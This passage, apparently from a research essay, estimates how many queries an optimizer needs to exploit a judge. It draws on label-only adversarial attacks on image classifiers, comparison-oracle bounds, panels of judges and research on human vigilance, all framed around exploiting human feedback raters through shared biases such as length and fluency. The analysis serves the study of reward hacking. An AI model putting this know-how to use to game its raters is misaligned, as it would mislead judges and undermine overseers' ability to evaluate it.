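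The saving is easiest to see in HopSkipJump's direction estimate. If the boundary is nearly flat, $d$ numbers describe a change, and the attacker has $B$ answers, with $B$ much smaller than $d$, then the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}}$$

With 100 answers and 150,528 numbers, the cosine is 0.02, so the estimate is about 89 degrees off, barely better than a random guess. HopSkipJump still makes progress. With 972 numbers, 100 answers give a cosine of about 0.25. The number of queries needed for equal accuracy grows in proportion to $d$, so the smaller search needs about 1/155 as many.

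A subspace picked at random would bring no such gain, because it would leave out most of the true direction, which cancels the benefit of searching fewer dimensions. The attacker has to know something about the target, in this case that image classifiers are sensitive to broad, smooth patterns. Shukla and colleagues checked this by replacing the smooth waves with the same number of random patterns, and the success rate fell from 67% to 33%. They also restricted Sign-OPT to smooth patterns, and its success rate rose from 44% to 56%. So a good subspace helps other methods too, though by less than the formula suggests.

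An optimizer can similarly vary an answer's length, tone and confidence instead of its individual words. This can save many queries if those features affect the verdict, but it will miss any exploit that depends on something else.

### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have since reduced the number of queries further, but label-only attacks still need many. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a method that uses queries more efficiently than 13 others, but they still call the number of queries such attacks need "prohibitive" for practical use.

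*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers targeted attacks, where the main difficulty is finding any direction that leads to the desired label. The attacker starts with one image that the classifier already gives that label, makes rotated, cropped, recoloured and noisy versions of it, and uses one query to test the direction each version suggests. Once a direction leads to the label, the attacker refines the result with the search from RayS.

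The table shows how often attacks succeeded within each query budget. Attacks could change each colour value by up to 3% of its range for CIFAR-10 and 20% for ImageNet.

| Images and method | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 4% | 9% | 32% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, GuidedRay | 14% | 31% | 70% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, GuidedRay, hardened classifier | 2% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
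| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 15% | 18% | 26% | 36% |
| ImageNet, GuidedRay | 17% | 25% | 36% | 40% |
| ImageNet, GuidedRay, 30 example images | 36% | 51% | 71% | 77% |

RayS had succeeded on nearly every ImageNet photograph in untargeted attacks, but on its own it produced no targeted successes within 5,000 queries.

The last row shows how much prior knowledge helps. An attacker with 30 examples of the desired category does nearly as well after 500 queries as an attacker with one example does after 5,000. On ImageNet, a direction taken from an example of the desired category leads to the desired label about 10% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a direction taken from some other image.

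The classifier itself makes an even larger difference. GuidedRay's success rate on CIFAR-10 drops from 81% to 6% when the classifier has been hardened by training on adversarial examples. The rate barely rises between 3,000 and 5,000 queries, so a somewhat larger budget would probably not help much. Brendel and colleagues had earlier found a company's image-recognition service harder to fool than the usual research models, and most of the image changes that fooled it were much larger.

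### People as targets

None of these numbers carries over directly to human judges. Some differences between people and classifiers raise the count and others lower it.

HopSkipJump's first round needs about 100 nearly identical images, which a classifier labels with no memory of the others. A person who read 100 versions of one argument would soon notice, and would probably start to judge the differences between versions or lose patience, which raises the number of judgments needed. The optimizer could show each version to a different person, but then it can't easily tell whether a verdict changed because of the message or because of the judge. Similar queries can cause problems with machines too. Chen and colleagues point out that an online service may treat a flood of them as fraud. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) observes that label-only attacks usually count all queries equally, although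 some kinds can get the attacker into trouble. One earlier attack that avoids the troublesome kind makes about ten million queries for every 1,000 troublesome ones, which would be too expensive with paid readers.

Unlike a typical classifier, people also often give different answers to the same question. If a judge's verdict is correct 75% of the time, it gives at most 0.19 bits of information instead of one, so RayS's 574 queries would become at least 3,000. At 60%, they would become about 20,000.

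The damage would be worse for a method like HopSkipJump, which makes most of its queries right at the boundary, where a classifier's answers are most informative. A person's answer there is close to a coin toss, whatever small change the optimizer makes. Suppose that a small edit moves approval to 51% if it helps and to 49% if it hurts. Each verdict then carries at most 0.0003 bits about which happened, so the optimizer needs about 3,500 verdicts to get one bit.

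Noise does help the optimizer in one way, because it makes the approval rate work like a score. A classifier gives the same label every time until an attacker finds the boundary, but among human judges a weak message still gets some votes and a slightly better one gets slightly more. This reduces the number of judgments needed when successes are rare, though estimating an approval rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 judgments.

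Unlike images, arguments also don't vary continuously. An attacker can blend two photographs half and half, but there is no halfway point between two arguments, so the binary search doesn't work on them. Many label-only methods also rely on the shape of the boundary. According to *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), some of the efficient ones treat it as flat, because it usually curves little near natural images. Words have no obvious equivalent. Even in the spam experiment, Suya and colleagues left out the two whole-number features because their method could handle only continuous ones. These limits raise the number of queries for methods that depend on geometry, but they don't affect an optimizer that only compares a few styles of writing.

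A "small change" is clearly defined for an image, but there is no settled definition for an argument. Inserting the word "not" reverses a claim, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The size of the change doesn't matter for an exploit, so the optimizer can rewrite without limit. This lowers the number of queries needed, possibly by a lot. When Shukla and colleagues allowed four times as much overall change, their success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 20% to 67% with the same query budget. In *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) dropped the similarity requirement and started from a plain grey image. With access to the classifier's scores, they reached any chosen ImageNet category every time, using 1,701 queries on average. They reported a median of more than 10,000 for an earlier method. Part of the reduction came from searching for a small patch and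 tiling it across the image.

These query counts are for fooling one classifier on one image, and the attacker usually starts again with the next image. This corresponds to persuading one judge once. A reliable exploit takes more queries to find, but the optimizer can reuse it.

It is also unclear whether people are more like the ordinary classifier or the hardened one. Most adults have had years of practice with advertising and sales talk, which might work like training on adversarial examples. But adversarial training protects a classifier mainly against the kinds of attack it was trained on, and an optimizer may find a kind that its human judges haven't seen before.

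## How many comparisons does a search need if preferences are all it sees?

The counts for image classifiers show how many queries particular attacks used. Optimization theorists can also prove how many queries every method needs, including methods nobody has invented yet, but only for judges who satisfy certain assumptions. They model the judge as a *comparison oracle*, which takes two points and answers only which one is better. Here each point is a message described by $d$ numbers, such as its length, its formality and how confident it sounds. The number $d$ is the *dimension*. The judge has an approval score $f$ for every point. The optimizer never sees these scores, but has to find a message whose score is as close as possible to the highest one.

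### Which way is up?

Suppose messages vary only in length and formality. Each message is a point on a map, with longer messages further east and more formal ones further north. The height of the ground at each point represents approval of that message. The optimizer has access to its position on the map but not its height.

The optimizer shows a judge the current message and a slightly longer one. If east on a compass stands for longer and north for more formal, a preference for the longer message means that the steepest way up lies in the eastern half. If the judge also prefers a slightly more formal message to the current one, it lies in the north-eastern quarter. To split that quarter, the optimizer takes a small step north-west, at right angles to the middle of the quarter, by making the current message slightly shorter and more formal. If the judge prefers the result to the current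 message, the steepest way up lies between north-east and north. Otherwise, it lies between north-east and east. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten comparisons narrow it from 360 degrees to about a third of a degree.

Preferences can't show how quickly approval rises, because doubling every approval score would leave them unchanged, but the optimizer can still use them to find how far to move. *Parallel Distributed Block Coordinate Descent Methods based on Pairwise Comparison Oracle* (Matsui, Kumagai and Kanamori, 2014) uses a line search that keeps doubling its step until the judge stops preferring the new message. By then the search has passed the best point on the line, and it closes in on that point by halving the interval. The paper also shows that when two features interact, a search that changes one feature at a time zigzags and takes far more steps than one that changes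 both together.

### Judges who make mistakes

Judges are less reliable when two messages are almost equally good. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, assume that a judge picks the better of $x$ and $y$ with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \min\left\{\delta_0,\ \mu\,|f(x)-f(y)|^{\kappa-1}\right\}$$

A mistake here is a verdict that contradicts the judge's own approval scores, whether or not the message is correct. $\mu$ measures how sensitive the judge is, and $\delta_0$ limits the judge's edge over a coin toss. If $\kappa = 1$, that edge has the same minimum for every pair. If $\kappa = 2$, it can shrink in proportion to the gap between the two scores. The Bradley–Terry model fits the second case, with an edge of about a quarter of the gap when the gap is small, so $\kappa = 2$ describes people better.

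For $\kappa = 2$, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht prove that no method can guarantee an average shortfall from the best score that falls faster than about $\sqrt{d/T}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons. Their own method achieves about $d\sqrt{d/T}$. Setting each expression equal to a target shortfall $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T \approx \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{at least, and}\quad T \approx \frac{d^3}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{with their method}$$

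If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, the best possible message would beat the optimizer's message only 52.5% of the time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, getting this close takes between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons in 10 dimensions, and between 10,000 and 100 million in 100 dimensions.

The proof of the lower limit uses the same kind of counting as Fano's inequality. It sets up at least $2^{d/8}$ possible hills that differ only in where the summit is, so the optimizer has about $d/8$ bits to learn. The hills are so similar that swapping one for another changes the odds of any verdict by an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, so each verdict provides information proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Dividing the bits needed by the bits per verdict gives a lower limit on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

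The method picks one feature at random, runs a line search along it, moves to the best point and starts again with another feature. It repeats each comparison until the answer is clear. If two messages were equally good, the repeats could go on forever, so the method compares several points on each line. On a hill that curves everywhere, if two of three evenly spaced points tie, the third must be noticeably better or worse.

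Later work has closed the gap in some cases. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proves that even an optimizer that sees noisy scores needs a number of queries that grows at least as the square of the dimension. Two noisy scores are enough to produce one noisy comparison, so the same limit applies to comparisons. Kumagai (2017), in *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit*, uses this argument to extend the bound to comparisons and gives a method that matches it up to slowly growing factors. The method matches the bound only if a technical parameter of the search region doesn't grow with the dimension, which is possible for some regions, such as a ball. The count is then about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 10,000 comparisons in 10 dimensions and a million in 100.

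These lower limits on comparisons assume that the optimizer can only compare messages within a limited region. In the proof by Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, this region shrinks around the summit as comparisons increase. An optimizer that can exaggerate the differences between messages may do better. Shamir finds a faster rate for noisy scores when the hill is quadratic.

The number of comparisons depends heavily on how judges' mistakes vary with the gap between messages. If judges were equally reliable on every pair, the shortfall could shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons, and ten times the accuracy would not take a hundred times as many. People may instead be worse at telling close messages apart than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, study judges whose edge over chance shrinks roughly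 like the $p$-th power of a small gap. The number of comparisons then grows as $\varepsilon^{-2p}$ on a hill that curves everywhere. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 100 if $p = 1$ and a million if $p = 3$. On hills that may be nearly flat at the top, the number their method needs grows as $\varepsilon^{-4p}$.

### Judges who never make mistakes

Two papers from 2026 work out how many comparisons a search needs when judges always answer according to their preferences. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) extends the compass search to $d$ dimensions. The method takes two dimensions at a time and looks for a direction in which approval stays level. It does this $d-1$ times, choosing level directions that are all at right angles to each other. Only one line is at right angles to all of them, and it runs straight up and down the hill. A final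 comparison shows which direction along the line is uphill.

The method needs at most

$$(d-1)\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{51\sqrt{d-1}}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 1$$

comparisons, which is of order $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$. In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the error in the direction, and 0.1 corresponds to about 6 degrees. Scheinberg and Xiong also prove that every method needs more than $(d-1)\log_2\frac{1}{\pi\varepsilon} - 1$ comparisons, because an unlucky answer never rules out more than half of the remaining directions. The two expressions grow almost equally fast with $d$. In 100 dimensions, they give 1,288 and 165.

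Knowing the direction is only enough for one step. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, give a method for the whole climb that needs on the order of

$$\sqrt{A}\left[d\log(2dA) + \log^2(2A)\right], \qquad A = \frac{LR^2}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. Here $R$ is the distance from the first message to the best one, $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change, and $\varepsilon$ is again the shortfall in approval. The first message can be at most $LR^2/2$ below the best, so $A = 100$ means reducing the largest possible shortfall by a factor of 50.

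In each round, the optimizer estimates the steepest way up and moves to the best point in that direction. It adds the direction to a running sum of earlier directions, then looks for the best point on the plane through the first message, the current message and the direction of that sum. Because the optimizer uses earlier directions, the number of rounds grows with $\sqrt{A}$. An earlier comparison method that doesn't use them needs a number of comparisons that grows with $A$.

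The table gives the counts for three dimensions. For a single direction and an error of 0.1, it lists the proven minimum and the number that is always enough. The third column uses the formula above with $A = 100$ and natural logarithms, and the last uses $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. These two columns describe the same task if $LR^2$ is 10 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Both leave out constants, so their values are only orders of magnitude.

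| Dimensions | One direction, no mistakes | Whole search, no mistakes | Whole search, mistakes on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 to 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 165 to 1,300 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 16,700 to 160,000 | 1.5 million | 10 billion |

The missing constants can be very large. Richtárik and Mahran also give an explicit upper limit on the number of comparisons their method can use. For $A = 100$, the limit is about 9 million for both 10 and 100 dimensions, and 35 million for 10,000. In 10 dimensions, about 99% of these comparisons go to the searches on planes, which need the same number of comparisons in any dimension. Their explicit lower limit is only 12 comparisons for 10,000 dimensions. The theory therefore gives a much better idea of how the count grows than of how large it is.

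### Why one bit is almost as good as a score

Richtárik and Mahran show that an optimizer that sees only comparisons needs just a logarithmic factor more queries than one that sees exact scores. With exact scores, the best methods need on the order of $d\sqrt{A}$ queries, and no method can do better when $A$ is between 32 and $d^2$. Comparisons can't do much better than scores either, because two exact scores determine the comparison.

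To find the direction in which the judge's approval rises fastest, the optimizer needs to know how much each feature matters relative to the others. It can learn this by testing tradeoffs. If a judge likes both length and formality, the optimizer can offer a message that is slightly longer but slightly less formal and see whether the judge prefers it to the current one. It then adjusts the amounts, halving the range of possible exchange rates between the two features each time. It repeats this for each remaining feature, and each exchange rate takes a modest number of comparisons.

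Comparisons don't show how steep the objective function is, and the usual fast methods need the steepness to set the length of each step. Richtárik and Mahran avoid this problem by searching for the best point along each line and plane.

Noisy scores have no great advantage either, since Jamieson, Nowak and Recht prove the same $\sqrt{d/T}$ limit for an optimizer that sees scores with random errors. An optimizer could also ask the judge to pick the best of several messages, but *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023) finds that a choice among $m$ messages reduces the number of queries only by a factor of about $\log m$. Showing 16 messages instead of two would reduce it about fourfold, but the judge would have to read eight times as much per query.

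### Effective dimension

The number of comparisons a search needs grows at least in proportion to the dimension, and with its square when judges make mistakes on close pairs. The relevant dimension is the *effective dimension*, the number of independent directions of variation that affect the judge's verdict. It is not the number of words in a message or adjustable values in an AI model, because most changes to a message make no difference to the verdict.

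One direction can involve several features. If a judge likes length, headings and examples only because they make an answer look thorough, the three together may add just one dimension. If an optimizer can describe messages in 10,000 ways but has already identified the ten directions that matter, the first row of the table applies instead of the last. By the formula for judges who make mistakes, it needs one-millionth as many comparisons.

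Knowing that only a few features matter helps a lot, even without knowing which ones. There are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose ten features out of 10,000, so identifying the right ten takes at least 111 bits. In principle this adds little to the search. In practice it can take many more comparisons, depending on how many features the optimizer can test at once, and a method that measures every feature in turn gains nothing from most of them being irrelevant. Scheinberg and Xiong mention an earlier method that estimates the uphill direction by assuming that only a few features matter.

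Shukla and colleagues relied on a similar reduction in their attack on image classifiers. How far an optimizer can reduce the effective dimension for human judges depends on what information it already has about people.

### Do people fit the assumptions?

The formulas for the whole search assume *convexity*, which roughly means that approval forms a single hill. In Scheinberg and Xiong's version, if a judge likes two messages at least as much as a third, the judge must also like any blend of the two at least as much as the third. A judge who likes both two-sentence answers and full essays but dislikes anything in between breaks this rule. A search that starts with short answers may then never reach essays, even if the judge likes them more. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht note that their lower limit still holds for larger classes of functions, including ones with many hills, so dropping the convexity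 assumption can't reduce the number of comparisons needed in the worst case.

This is less of an obstacle to finding an exploit than to finding the best message. These formulas all give the number of comparisons needed to get close to a summit, but an exploit only has to raise approval. A gain of 0.4 points is enough to win 60% of comparisons with the original message, and climbing a smaller hill may achieve that. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) studies a similarly modest goal, which is roughly to find a point where small changes no longer clearly improve the result.

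The judge must also rank messages in one stable order. Scheinberg and Xiong do not need approval to be a number, and the strength of a preference can change as long as its direction doesn't. But if the judge prefers message A to B, B to C, and C to A, no message is best, and an optimizer that always moves to the preferred one will never settle.

Repeating a question helps with random mistakes. Richtárik and Mahran show that if each answer is right with at least some fixed probability above one half, majority votes make their method work again. For 100 dimensions, judges who are right 75% of the time and a 5% risk of failure, their formula requires 153 votes per comparison, which raises the limit from 9 million to 1.4 billion. Repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. The optimizer could ask other people instead, but they may have different preferences.

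Majority votes also fail if judges' choices approach a coin toss on close pairs. For $A = 100$, the searches on planes have to get within about $5 \times 10^{-23}\,LR^2$ of the best score, and no person could tell apart messages with scores that close. The last column of the table is therefore the more realistic one for human judges. Richtárik and Mahran leave open the best possible count for this kind of noise.

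Scheinberg and Xiong's guarantee also assumes that messages can vary smoothly. To find a direction to within 0.1 in 100 dimensions, it allows steps of only about 1/800 of the radius at which the lines of equal approval curve. If that radius corresponds to 400 words, the largest allowed step is half a word. Larger steps are easier for a person to judge, but they can point the optimizer in the wrong direction because the lines curve. The guarantee also assumes there are no plateaus, regions where the judge is indifferent between all messages. People's preferences have many plateaus, since hardly anyone cares whether an answer has 90 words or 91.

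An isolated exploit, such as a phrase that works only in its exact wording, is a single spike on a flat landscape. Halving the range of directions doesn't help find it. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* describes each query in such a search as informative about only one of $d$ possible locations, so the dimension $d$ here counts the places where the exploit could be. For exact phrases, that number can be far larger than the number of features that affect a judge's approval.

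## Do complex and varied human judges cost more to exploit?

The searches in the last section try to raise a single, fixed approval score. Human judges differ from one another, and each forms opinions in complicated ways. Research on machine classifiers only partly supports the idea that an optimizer would therefore need more queries to exploit them. Complexity raises the number of queries if it makes a judge's flaws hard to predict from general knowledge about judges, but otherwise it may add very few.

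### What an attacker doesn't know

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) compare an attacker who can only query a classifier with one who knows it completely. An attack is a rule for changing every possible input by at most a fixed amount, and its damage is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong after the change. Głuch and Urbanke define query complexity as the fewest queries an attacker needs to do at least half the damage possible with full knowledge, for at least 99% of the classifiers that training could have produced. For example, if full knowledge would allow 40% damage, the attacker limited to queries must do at least 20%.

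This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows which inputs occur, what their correct labels are and how the classifier learns. It doesn't know the random sample of training examples or any random choices made during training. If it knew those too, it could rebuild the classifier without any queries. After its queries, the attacker has to commit to one rule for all inputs, so the attack resembles a writing habit that works on one judge across many topics.

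Let $s$ be the largest probability that any single fixed attack works on a randomly drawn classifier, and let $\kappa$ be the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. Głuch and Urbanke's first theorem gives a minimum for the number of queries $q$:

$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

The proof relies on each sequence of answers leading the attacker to only one attack. Three yes-or-no queries have eight possible sequences of answers, so they can lead to at most eight attacks. If no attack works on more than 1% of classifiers, eight attacks together cover at most 8% of them. Covering 99% takes at least 99 attacks, which requires at least seven queries, with 128 possible sequences of answers. In general, $2^q \times s$ must be at least $1-\kappa$.

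### Memory and simple rules

The size of $s$ depends on how the classifier learns. A *nearest-neighbour* classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Głuch and Urbanke put two classes on two parallel lines and scatter training examples at random along both. Where one line has a wide gap between examples, a small push toward the other line makes the classifier mislabel an input. Finding one gap doesn't help locate distant ones, so an attack that works on one scattering rarely works on another. As the number of training examples grows, $s$ shrinks exponentially and the minimum number of queries grows in proportion. The proof covers an attacker who wants a certain share of the possible damage, which depends on the distance between the lines. It doesn't cover an attacker who would settle for half.

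A classifier that separates the same two lines with a straight boundary is much easier to attack. The attacker can use binary search to find two points on the boundary, which determine the line. Each search needs ten queries to locate a point to within about a thousandth of the distance searched, regardless of how many examples the classifier learned from. Głuch and Urbanke expect this result but don't prove it.

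Two judges may be right equally often but decide differently. One who decides each question by recalling the most similar case from her past is like the nearest-neighbour classifier, while one who prefers longer answers on every topic is more like the straight line.

Głuch and Urbanke also study a *quadratic network*, a small neural network that learns to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in $d$ dimensions. Its boundary is a stretched sphere (an ellipsoid). Describing an ellipsoid takes about $d^2$ numbers, so about $d^2$ queries are probably enough to attack the network. They argue that an attack needs at least on the order of $d$ queries, because the attacker can't know in advance which way the ellipsoid points. They prove this minimum only for a simplified model where all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap. For 500 dimensions, ignoring constants, the estimated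 minimum is 500 queries, and 250,000 are probably enough.

In an earlier experiment that they cite, a 500-dimensional network of this kind had an estimated error rate of about $10^{-20}$. Even so, changing inputs by about 0.18, less than the 0.3 gap between the spheres, could make it misclassify half of them. So high accuracy doesn't stop an attacker with full knowledge.

Complexity and variety can raise the number of queries an outsider needs, but only if the remaining errors are hard to predict. Suppose the classifier's error rate is $\delta$, an attacker with full knowledge could do damage $\eta$, and no input is more than $C$ times as likely as average to be misclassified. Głuch and Urbanke show that the minimum number of queries is then $\log_2 \frac{\eta}{3C\delta}$. If $\eta$ is one half and errors are equally likely everywhere, so that $C=1$, the minimum is about four queries for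 an error rate of 1% and about 17 for an error rate of one in a million. But if training produces the same 1% of errors every time, $C$ is 100 and the formula guarantees no protection.

Developers can also add unpredictability on purpose. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that combines any existing classifier with random choices that the attacker can't see, and at most doubles its error rate. The minimum number of queries is then of order

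$$\frac{\text{distance between the classes}}{\sqrt{d} \times \text{largest allowed change}}$$

In 10,000 dimensions, a minimum on the order of ten holds only if the attacker changes inputs by at most a thousandth of the distance between the classes. This kind of defence would do little against an optimizer that can rewrite a message from scratch.

In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study a harder task, in which a *perfect* attacker receives a list of inputs and must find a successful change for every input that has one. They prove that, under some conditions, if such an attacker needs only a few queries per input, developers can train a robust classifier from a modest number of examples. So when robust training needs many examples under those conditions, perfect attacks need many queries.

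They also describe a very simple classifier that no fixed number of queries can check, because it treats a single unknown point differently from all others. This is the submarine game with infinitely many squares. A judge with one odd weakness could likewise have simple opinions and still take many queries to exploit.

### Flaws that people share

The theorem suggests an analogy to human judges, though nobody has proved a version for people. The classifier corresponds to a judge picked at random, the learning method to human psychology in general, and the hidden training sample to that judge's education and experience. An attack corresponds to a strategy for winning approval, and $s$ is the share of judges on whom the best single strategy works.

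To succeed with 99% of judges, an optimizer needs at least about one query per judge if one strategy works on half of them, and at least about ten if no strategy works on more than one in 1,000. These figures assume that judges never answer at random. If a verdict is right only 75% of the time, the minimum of ten rises to roughly 50.

An optimizer that aims to persuade only half of the judges needs no queries in the first case, because the logarithm of $0.5/0.5$ is zero. It can use the same strategy on everyone. The bound therefore protects judges only against the exploitation of flaws that few other people have. It gives almost no protection to judges who share a bias, however complex they are in other ways.

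When flaws are idiosyncratic, the optimizer also has to make new queries for each judge. At ten queries each, a million judges would take ten million queries, unless the optimizer can recognise susceptible people another way.

The analogy leaves out the queries an optimizer may need to find out which biases people share, and these may be the largest part of the total. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker already knows how the classifier learns, but an optimizer does not start with a complete account of human psychology. The theorem covers only what the optimizer must then learn about each particular judge.

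Some evidence suggests that people share important biases. For example, even clinicians tend to choose longer answers. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes a fast, largely automatic tendency to take confident, fluent text as a sign of competence, and cites evidence that readers share it. Machines may share flaws too. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) discusses a conjecture that if two models are both accurate but easy to fool, inputs that fool one will also fool the other.

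Average win rates don't show whether judges share a bias. A style that wins 55% of comparisons may give every judge a slight push, or it may always win with 10% of judges and make no difference to the rest. To tell these apart, a researcher has to test the same judges repeatedly. Training an optimizer on everyone's verdicts together doesn't require this distinction. But one judge's quirk barely affects a reward model trained on hundreds of judges, while a bias they all share adds up. Ordinary training on human feedback therefore favours the exploits that work on the most people.

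### Panels

A developer could ask several judges about each message and give the optimizer only the majority verdict. The table applies the theorem to a panel of nine judges, picked independently from a large population, and to an optimizer that must succeed 99% of the time. Each majority verdict takes nine human judgments.

| Best single strategy works on | Minimum queries, one judge | Best strategy wins a majority of nine | Minimum panel decisions |
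|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of judges | 1 | 73% of the time | 1 |
| 10% | 4 | 0.09% | 11 |
| 1% | 7 | about 1 in 80 million | 27 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 1 in 8 trillion | 43 |

Panels are a good defence against idiosyncratic flaws, because five of the nine judges would need to have the same one. But if more than half of the population shares a bias, panels are easier to exploit than single judges. A strategy that works on 60% of individual judges works on 73% of panels, and this figure approaches 100% as panels get larger. Panels also raise the minimum number of judgments by less if the optimizer can see how each member voted, since nine separate votes can carry up to nine bits.

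Rotating judges has a similar limitation. If an optimizer needs ten queries to find a judge's particular weakness and the judge leaves after five, those five queries are wasted. But the replacement probably shares the first judge's more common biases, so what the optimizer has learned about length or tone remains useful. New judges also lack the experience that might have made the old ones suspicious.

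### Judges who learn

The theorem assumes that the classifier stays the same throughout the attack, but human judges may change. If judges grow tired of long answers after 5,000 comparisons, an optimizer that needs 10,000 to learn the preference will never finish, and its early data will mislead it. Such changes could increase the number of judgments needed to find an exploit more than complexity does, and they can also make an exploit stop working after the optimizer has found it.

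Learning requires feedback, though. In a review of a book by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, Harkness (2020) writes that people learn whom to trust by trusting and sometimes finding out that they were wrong. She cites experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at telling who deserved trust. A judge who compares AI answers but never finds out which ones were correct can't learn this way. Judges may also get little practice. If 200 judges split 20,000 comparisons evenly, each sees only 100 pairs.

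General suspicion doesn't help much in a preference comparison either. A judge who distrusts both answers still has to choose one, and may choose the longer one as before. Suspicion makes a judge harder to exploit only if the judge suspects the particular feature that the optimizer is using.

Judges who compare notes have a better chance of noticing an exploit. If each of 1,000 judges sees one oddly padded answer, none has much reason to be suspicious, but together they can see a pattern. Some computer security defences similarly record past queries and check them for signs of an attack, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) cites several. But discussion can also spread opinions. If judges persuade each other that thorough-looking answers are better, a weakness that a few had becomes shared, and a panel no longer protects against it.

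### Does vigilance raise the cost?

Mercier is the best-known defender of the view that people are hard to fool. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews experiments on *epistemic vigilance*, the checks people apply to what others tell them. People compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate the arguments. Mercier's later work gathers evidence that most propaganda, advertising and religious persuasion has little effect on the people it targets.

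If vigilance makes successful strategies rarer, the optimizer needs more queries, and how many more depends on how it searches. Suppose vigilance reduces the share of styles that work from one in 100 to one in 1,000. An optimizer that tests styles one at a time, as in the coin puzzle, needs about ten times as many comparisons. One that can split the candidates evenly with each query needs only 3.3 more bits of information, or about 115 more comparisons if verdicts are right 60% of the time.

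Vigilance also has gaps that many people share. Checking a claim against existing beliefs doesn't stop a false claim that agrees with them, and people share many mistaken beliefs. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that scholars have exaggerated how gullible people are, but is not persuaded that vigilance makes deception rare. Mercier's evidence is also mostly about whether people accept claims. A judge who rejects an unfamiliar claim may still prefer the longer of two answers that make the same familiar claim.

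Text from AI models may not set off these checks. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that people treat fluency as a sign of knowledge because a person needs knowledge and effort to speak fluently about a difficult subject. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The fluency is real, but it doesn't carry the information it would in a person. The same is true of a model's helpfulness and its apparent lack of self-interest. People have learned to discount advertisers' claims partly because they know advertisers want to sell something, whereas a chatbot has no visible motive.

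On this account, people look for reasons to doubt a message and accept it by default if they find none. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* makes a similar argument directly against Mercier. It agrees with him about human communication, where confident speakers risk their reputations if they are wrong. But a model trained toward what readers prefer can sound equally trustworthy without that risk.

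Knowing that a machine wrote a text may not keep people from being misled by it. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that who participants thought wrote a text appeared to have no bearing on whether its misinformation misled them. Participants attributed accurate AI-written health texts to AI 69.7% of the time, but pseudoscientific texts only 48.5% of the time. If people distrusted anything that sounded like AI, they would suspect the accurate texts more often.

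Maynard says his hypothesis has not yet been tested directly, though some parts of it have better support than the whole. He cites experiments in which fluent statements seemed truer even to people who knew the facts, and others in which explicit warnings did not remove the effect. But those experiments did not test whether people are less vigilant toward an AI model than toward an equally fluent person, which the hypothesis depends on.

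Maynard also lists conditions under which he would expect people to stay vigilant, including warnings that the AI may mislead, repeated and clear feedback about its errors, strong knowledge of the subject, high stakes and the chance to check the AI's answer against other sources. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) also suggests that experience can correct the effect of fluency. Developers could provide several of these conditions for paid judges, though the experiments with warnings suggest that a warning alone may not be enough. It is also uncertain whether expertise would help, since Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more and are too confident that they would notice a problem.

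Part of human vigilance is learned, and people became more sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. Maynard leaves open whether AI text contains cues that people could learn to use in the same way. If it contains none, more experience with AI won't make judges harder to exploit.

Even if Maynard is right, fluency may do little to win a preference comparison between two AI answers, because both are usually fluent. It would mainly reduce the number of queries indirectly, by making judges less wary. They would then be less likely to notice what else the optimizer is varying, so more strategies would work and the optimizer would need fewer queries to find one.

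## Can a learned model of the judge replace most of the queries?

The counts so far are for an optimizer that asks a person every question. It can avoid many of those questions if it learns to predict the answers. A *surrogate* is a learned model of the judge that the optimizer can query as often as needed without asking a person. Reward models are surrogates, and so is a program that predicts which headlines readers will click on.

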